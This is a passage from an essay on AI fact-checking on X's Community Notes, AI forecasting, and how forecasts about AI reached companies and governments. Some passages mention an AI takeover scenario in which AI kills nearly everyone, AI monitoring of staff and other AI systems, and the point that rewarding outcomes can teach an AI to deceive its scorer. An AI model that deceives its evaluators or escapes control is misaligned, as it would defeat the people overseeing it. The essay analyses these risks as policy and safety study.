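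Studies disagree about whether AI notes succeed more often than human ones. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the think tank R Street, examined seven months of notes from 24 AI accounts. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts.

| Comparison | AI notes that X showed | Human notes that X showed |
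|---|---|---|
| R Street: all notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker: notes on the same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker: recalculated from people who rated every note on a post | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The studies probably conflict mainly because they compared different notes. R Street counted every human note, including those on obscure posts that hardly anyone rates. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already flagged, so they start with more promising posts but write their notes later. In Li and Bakker's experiment, on posts that both had written notes on, two-thirds of the human notes came before the AI's, and early notes collect more ratings. The last row removes the advantage of being early, but the remaining difference could be due to chance.

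Individual ratings are clearer evidence of quality and partisan balance. On a scale where "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, the AI's notes scored about 0.1 higher than human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. A separate imbalance predates AI writers. *Request a Note* (2025) found that among posts for which users had requested a note, Republicans' posts were more likely to get one than Democrats' posts. The finding alone is not enough to tell whether this reflects bias or a higher share of misleading posts by Republicans.

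A characteristic weakness of AI notes is correcting things that need no correction. In R Street's data, raters called the note unnecessary in half of the "not helpful" ratings for AI notes, compared with 42% for human notes. One AI note correctly identified where a meme character came from, but the post it corrected was a joke.

### Speed and silence

Notes have to appear quickly to do much good. Historically, they have appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). By one estimate, a note cuts later reposts by 46%. If reposts follow the same pattern as other engagement, a typical note prevents only about 9% of a post's reposts (0.46 × 20%). A note that appeared after 40% of the engagement would prevent about 28%.

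AI has increased the number of Community Notes more clearly than it has sped them up. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that the number of notes X shows each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers joined. They work on the programme at X's parent company, and their AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. It was first 60% of the time when it and another writer both proposed notes on a post. But half of all posts were more than three hours old when they reached even the longest list that AI writers work from. In R Street's data, the median AI note then waited six hours for a verdict, about as long as the median human note.

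Raters' time is the scarcer resource, and the company's AI writer uses it efficiently. Its notes made up 52% of those shown but took only 22% of all ratings, which is nearly four times as many shown notes per rating as everyone else's. It achieves this partly by predicting which posts are likely to get a successful note, skipping most of the others, and deleting its own notes when early ratings look bad. This saves volunteers' effort, but it could steer the program away from false claims that one political side wants to believe.

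Community Notes works worst on those claims. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts claimed that one candidate had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The false claim arose from a one-minute delay in a news agency's data feed. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* found 60 notes on 29 such posts, which together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes were accurate, and AI programs had written some of them. X showed none, because raters could not agree. One of X's AI tools also drafted a note that supported the rumour, because it had confirmed that the screenshot was real but had not checked whether the claim was true.

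This failure was part of a wider pattern. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, studied 1.9 million notes and traced the problem to the rule that both sides must agree. Before the midterm elections in November 2026, the monitoring company NewsGuard reported that 93.1% of the false election claims it had found on X carried no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). AI can write a more neutral note, and in R Street's data X showed 15.8% of AI notes about politics and 5.7% of human ones, but AI cannot make both sides agree, as the rule requires. A dispute over whether an AI model is dangerous could stall for the same reason once parties have taken sides.

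Control over writing Community Notes has also become concentrated. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in early May 2026, and described the people behind such accounts as hobbyists and researchers. DiResta (2026) later reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six dominant ones. X's owner, Elon Musk, had promoted accounts spreading the Los Angeles rumour. Human raters can still reject a biased note, and X has published its AI writer's code. But raters can't overrule a decision not to write a note, so outside writers remain an important check.

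### Why overseers have few such tools

Parliaments, regulators and auditors could use AI to watch powerful organisations, as Finnveden hopes, but there are few public examples of this. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has used software for years to search trading records for signs of insider dealing. No legislature, regulator or audit office is publicly known to rely on an AI forecaster to oversee a frontier AI developer or an army.

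Legal duties are one reason for caution. British courts require officials to consider consultation results conscientiously, and to think about how a decision would affect equality before they make it. The Consultation Institute warns that an AI-written assessment with undetected errors might not meet that standard. DSIT acknowledges that it is legally unresolved whether officials have properly read and considered every response if AI sorts them. If a regulator punished a company based on an AI's analysis, the company's lawyers would probably ask how the AI reached it.

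Procurement leads public bodies to rely on companies they may need to oversee. The UK government built Redbox, an AI assistant for civil servants that had 5,330 users at its peak. It stopped developing Redbox after companies such as Microsoft added similar assistants to software that departments already used. That decision probably saved money, but it also made the state more dependent on outside suppliers. Consult was built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. An official who used that model to assess OpenAI's safety claims would need some assurance that it was impartial, which might come from comparing its answers with those of competitors' models.

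Evidence can be harder to get than a model. DiResta's election bot drafts corrections for X, but many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and reading posts on X costs money. The bot often has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats what an election official has already said. A regulator's AI would have a worse version of this problem, because it could not see a frontier developer's unpublished experiments without legal powers or the company's consent.

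Public-interest uses also appear to have much less money behind them. The UK government puts the staff cost of analysing all its consultations at £20 million a year, while its military partnership with Palantir could be worth up to £150 million a year on average. R Street valued seven months of AI fact-checking on X at between $577,000 and $3.4 million in professional labour, while Bridgewater's AI fund manages billions. These figures cover costs, possible contracts, labour saved and investors' assets, so their ratios mean little. But a hedge fund can pay for a better forecaster out of its profits and an army has a procurement budget, whereas a regulator earns nothing by preventing an accident and has to ask a legislature for the money in advance.

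## Cases in which forecasts of AI reached the people deciding about it

Regulators may have few forecasting tools, but forecasts about AI have already reached company heads, investors and the vice president of the United States. People made nearly all of these forecasts, since AI forecasters have only recently matched the best humans. The recipients' responses are some of the most direct evidence available on whether decision-makers use forecasts.

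The record of these cases is also easy to misread. The public hears about a forecast mainly when somebody has a reason to talk about it, so the record may omit warnings that quietly stopped a project as well as warnings that nobody read. People who tell these stories already know what happened next, which can make a forecast that came true look more influential than it was. And nobody can rerun events without the forecast to see whether the same people would have made the same choice.

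### Google DeepMind asks the superforecasters

In late 2023 Google DeepMind asked superforecasters when frontier models would reach certain "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm unless its developer added safeguards. The forecasters expected some of these levels in 2025 or 2027, according to *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk by one of the company's researchers. The researcher presented the forecast with results showing that scores on most of the company's tests of dangerous abilities had risen by 10 to 20% in the two or three months between one Gemini model and the next. A few weeks of trying to improve the models' performance added about another 30%. The researcher concluded that the company needed harder tests and clear thresholds for action.

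Google DeepMind published its first safety framework, with thresholds of this kind, in May 2024. It was the third frontier developer to publish one, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, so it would probably have done so without the superforecasters. The dates they forecast may have made the work seem more urgent, but no public document describes a decision that depended on those dates.

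The company based its later actions on tests. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was much better than earlier models at tasks useful for cyberattacks, though still below the critical level. In response, the company tested more often and brought forward its safeguards. Gemini 3.1 Pro later crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies. If cyberattacks were among the dangers that the superforecasters expected in 2025, their forecast was too early, at least for Google's models. That would be unusual, given how often forecasters have underestimated AI. It would also be a minor mistake, because wasting some effort by preparing too early is less harmful than having no safeguards when they are needed.

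### Anthropic acts on what it expects

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is that the company's models improve as much in one year as they otherwise would have in two, largely because of automation. The company meets it if it can "observe or expect" this doubling. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

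Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) traces how the wording changed over three filings. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards. A week later it admitted that this had already happened. The admission is a good argument for acting on forecasts, because by the time a model's test scores show faster progress, the research that produced the model is over. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company had crossed its threshold by mid-July, although Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned against that view.

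The forecast apparently came from Anthropic's staff, and outsiders cannot check it. The filing does not state which future models the company means, or how much acceleration it expects and when. The evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's published assessment included some of its forecasts for future models.

Under the policy, a company at the threshold would monitor AI development more closely, including by using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and other AI systems. It would also do more security research and regularly check whether models do what people intend. In early November, Anthropic was considering a further change to the policy to keep people in control of frontier development, according to *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026).

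The largest change came on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. More than 100 technical employees moved from frontier work to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

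The forecast may have contributed to the delay, but Amodei gave a different explanation. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that the company wanted better security for its models and better alignment before training the next generation, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Pressure to slow down had also been building for months. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. By early September, AI companies had already made some temporary changes of pace. Former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify.

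Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A delay announced a month later suggests that something had changed. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished training other models and would have spent the weeks of the delay improving them anyway. Another replied that if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead, someone would blow the whistle.

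A single case can establish little about whether a forecast changed a decision, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose Anthropic had a 60% chance of delaying without the forecast and an 80% chance with it, and that the forecast could only have encouraged a delay. Then, given that the company did delay, the chance that the forecast made the difference is (80 − 60)/80, or 25%. If the chance of a delay without the forecast was only 20%, the result is 75%. The public evidence doesn't settle whether 60% or 20% is the better estimate.

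### Six weeks for two or three days

The day after Amodei's announcement, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, estimated how far the delay had pushed back dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate came from people using a mathematical model of AI progress, not from an AI forecaster.

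The effect is small because Anthropic's research continued during the delay. Its staff could still look for better methods with the models they had, and would have those methods ready when training began. Amodei also announced an experiment in which the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model to estimate how long such waiting periods would delay superintelligence. Waiting periods have a larger effect in that model because they apply repeatedly.

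| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The two sets of estimates support each other less than they seem to, because an error in the shared model would affect both. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is large. He assumes the waits apply throughout the period of rapid progress, which Anthropic has not promised.

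Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because a company may give up six weeks of its commercial lead while the world gains only a few days. But Lifland's estimate of two or three days measures postponement, which was not the main purpose of the delay, so it is a poor guide to how much safer the next model will be. If 100 people each spend six extra weeks on safety, that adds 600 weeks of work, or more than eleven years for one person.

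The estimate could not have influenced a decision Anthropic had already announced, and nobody is known to have changed their plans because of it since. It could still help legislators choose between rules. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two, which his proposed waiting period would not provide. Without the estimate, a lawmaker might reasonably assume that delaying a training run by six weeks delays the danger by six weeks.

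### A warning that reached the White House

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI systems that take over AI research within a few years and then, in one of its two endings, kill nearly everyone.

Vice President JD Vance discussed the scenario *AI 2027* with Ross Douthat of The New York Times in May 2025. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he did not know, because China might not pause too. That July, the administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. The administration would very probably have favoured speed without *AI 2027*, and one interview cannot establish what Vance thought privately. But his answer shows that someone can take a warning seriously and still see a reason to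 race. The scenario may even have strengthened that reason, because it describes a close contest between the United States and China.

Finnveden's argument about "unforced errors" holds only if a leader has read the forecast, believes that the danger is large, and believes that a rival can be persuaded to stop. The AI Futures Project seems to have recognised this, since its July 2026 proposal describes how countries and companies could delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by making AI laboratories more transparent.

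### Forecasts that became businesses

Leopold Aschenbrenner published his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him from its safety staff. The computing power used to train leading models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were contributing roughly as much again. Together they multiplied effective computing power by about ten each year, or 10,000 over four years. From these trends he concluded that by 2027 AI might well be able to do an AI researcher's job.

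He also started an investment fund with the same name as the essay. Its early backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of the year. It had bought shares in companies that make chips or supply power for AI and held a stake in Anthropic.

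The fund's direct effect on AI progress was probably small. The largest technology companies planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres. Even if the whole fund had gone into new construction, it would have added less than half a percent to that spending. The fund used much of its money to buy existing shares from other investors, which gives companies no new money, although higher share prices can make it easier for them to raise money later.

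Aschenbrenner's essay may have had a larger effect on opinion. It predicted that the US government would eventually take charge of building superintelligence. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to develop AI that matches or surpasses people at every kind of thinking. No public evidence shows that the commission got the idea from him, and worry about China was already widespread in Washington.

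Aschenbrenner had already responded in his essay to the charge that he was encouraging a race. He argued that a healthy American lead would make it possible to slow down at the critical moment and work on safety, and he urged AI companies to guard their secrets much better. Anthropic's delay is a small example of a company using its lead in this way. But the argument works only if whoever is ahead is willing to give up much of the lead, and if trying to build that lead does not make the rival speed up too.

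A forecast led more directly to a new company, Mechanize. Its founders, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, had worked at Epoch AI, a research group whose data on AI trends many safety researchers rely on. In March 2025, Erdil and Barnett argued in an Epoch newsletter that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work across the economy, not from automating research. The following month, the three founded Mechanize to build simulated workplaces where AI agents could learn office jobs. In their announcement, they put worldwide wages for the work they hoped to automate at $60 trillion a year.

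Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that the announcement seemed to confirm that Epoch's research had been contributing to frontier capabilities work. Besiroglu told TechCrunch that automating labour would create vast abundance and raise living standards. In a later essay, *The future of AI is already written*, the founders argued that full automation will happen whatever anyone decides, because societies that refuse a powerful technology fall behind those that adopt it.

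If the founders are right that automation is inevitable, Mechanize can have changed only its timing. Other companies were already building similar training environments, and Anthropic was buying from several suppliers, including Mechanize, according to TechCrunch in September 2025. The founders may therefore have brought some automation forward by weeks or months. But if automation is inevitable, any abundance it brings would also come without them, which undermines their claim to do good. Habryka's criticism has a similar weakness, because the founders' skills and views probably mattered more than Epoch's published data. Any company could read that data, and it also helps regulators decide which models are large enough to need oversight.

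### Whether the warnings inspired the companies

Some people who fear AI have long worried that their own warnings helped to create the leading AI companies. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were looking for money to start DeepMind. They met Peter Thiel, who became one of their first large investors, through a conference run by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky was one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, and the New York Times later reported that he made the introduction.

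Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky strongly opposed the company's creation and has written that its launch badly damaged humanity's chances of survival by ending a period of cooperation.

A 2015 email, made public through a lawsuit, shows how a warning about AI can lead someone to build it. Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would therefore be better for someone other than Google to get there first. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but can't be prevented has a reason to build it, and each founder who reasons this way gives the next one another rival to worry about.

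Once the companies existed, a technical forecast probably did more than the warnings to speed up research. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's error falls predictably as the computing power used to train it, C, grows. When that power is used as well as possible, error is proportional to C^(−0.05), so ten times more computing power cuts the error by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). A company could use this formula to estimate what a larger model would achieve before paying for it. Several of the researchers, including Amodei, worked at OpenAI and later helped to found Anthropic. The formula also helps safety researchers anticipate more capable models, but developers used it first, to plan their spending.

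Amodei warns about AI while building it, and defends this as a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him explaining that Anthropic shows responsible practices are possible, then uses competition to spread them. For instance, Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He says other companies then become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz likes this but objects that Anthropic also draws others into the race to build superintelligence. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place.

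Both sides have to decide how far back to trace responsibility. Anyone who blames the warnings for everything the AI companies have done should also credit them for the companies' safety teams and for the 1,386 employees who asked for help in slowing down. Neither blame nor credit is due if the companies would have appeared anyway, and some version of them probably would have. Google was already investing heavily in AI before OpenAI existed, and its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But a few committed founders might have changed the date by a year or more, and interviews can't establish when the companies would have appeared without them.

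### Ought and Elicit

The non-profit Ought set out to build tools for better reasoning because its founders thought this would make AI safer. Its early experiments, led by Andreas Stuhlmüller, tested whether people could answer hard questions by splitting them into small pieces for different people to solve separately. If so, people might be able to supervise a powerful AI by checking each piece of its work. In 2020 Ought released Elicit, a tool for recording forecasts, and later rebuilt it as a research assistant that used language models to find and summarise scientific papers.

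Stuhlmüller and his colleague Jungwon Byun explained the theory in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). Developers can reward an AI for its results or check the steps that lead to them. Rewarding results teaches an AI to do whatever scores well, including deceiving the person scoring it. Checking steps avoids this and works where results take decades to arrive, as in long-range forecasting or policy. Elicit was meant to prove that an AI built from steps people could inspect would be useful enough to compete. Stuhlmüller and Byun anticipated Finnveden's concern that AI's ability to build will improve faster than its ability to understand.

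Elicit succeeded as a product. It became a separate company in 2023, with $9 million from investors, and raised another $22 million in 2025 at a valuation of $100 million. It is a public benefit corporation, which is allowed to balance profit against a social purpose. Most of its users are researchers reviewing scientific literature, for example in medicine, where it saves them a great deal of reading. Nobody has published a measurement of how much it has helped safety researchers or people who make decisions about AI.

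The larger hope, that AI developers would follow Elicit's example, has mostly not come true. In 2023 OpenAI researchers found that rewarding each correct step taught a model mathematics better than rewarding only correct answers. This supports part of the theory, but the method also made models more capable. The industry then turned towards rewarding results. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its influential R1 model, released in January 2025, largely by rewarding correct final answers.

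Elicit's head start also shrank. By early 2025, Google and OpenAI both sold assistants that searched the web for many minutes and wrote reports with references. They would surely have built these without Elicit, so its lasting contribution may be a few years of better literature searches and some experience with checkable answers. It probably did little to bring powerful AI sooner, since it relied on other companies' models for much of its history. Elicit was designed for safety but neither clearly helped nor clearly harmed it, mainly because its customers wanted something else.

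### A forecast that a supporter set aside

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, supports a verified treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down. When he asked AI forecasters how likely such a treaty was, they gave chances of 1% and 2.2%. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he describes an "uh oh" moment before he set the figures aside. He admits that this was "a bad look", since he complains in the same post that other people will be too stubborn to trust AI forecasts.

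One of his reasons was that AI specialists, including people in his own movement, have sometimes predicted AI's course better than superforecasters. That is true of some technical milestones, but a treaty also depends on diplomacy, where they have no special record. Still, a forecaster that underestimates how fast AI will advance may also underestimate how alarmed governments will become, and it is too early to check the AI systems' own long-range forecasts. Two of the systems agreed, but that adds little evidence because AI models tend to make similar mistakes.

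These reasons justify giving the forecasts less weight, but not ignoring them. Suppose Alexander had privately put the chance at 10% and gave that estimate as much weight as the two AI forecasts together. One way to combine them is to average their log-odds, the scale that bot makers use to correct their forecasts. The two AI forecasts average about 1.5%, and averaging that with his 10% gives about 4%. He would still think the treaty more likely than the AI systems had forecast, but less likely than he had originally thought.

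Events since July 2026 have not clearly proved either side right. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and within a day the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, and neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea. The governments' inaction matters more than the companies' support because only governments can sign a treaty.

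The campaign could be worthwhile even if the 1% forecast is correct. Suppose the treaty would lower the chance of a catastrophe by five percentage points, and the campaign would raise the chance of a treaty from 1% to 2%. The campaign would then reduce the risk by 0.05 percentage points, which might be more than the same money could achieve elsewhere. Lifland and his colleagues think a deal with China is probably necessary to make the risk very small, so they may consider even a poor chance worth pursuing. To compare the campaign with other projects, Alexander would need to know how much it could change the odds of a treaty. That is a causal question, and it is harder for an AI forecaster than the one he asked.

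He was therefore right to keep supporting the treaty but wrong if he gave the forecasts no weight. He could also have asked the same systems about nearer events, such as whether the two governments would begin formal talks within a year on inspecting data centres. That question is much more like those AI forecasters have a record of answering, and the answer would arrive in time for his movement to change its plans.
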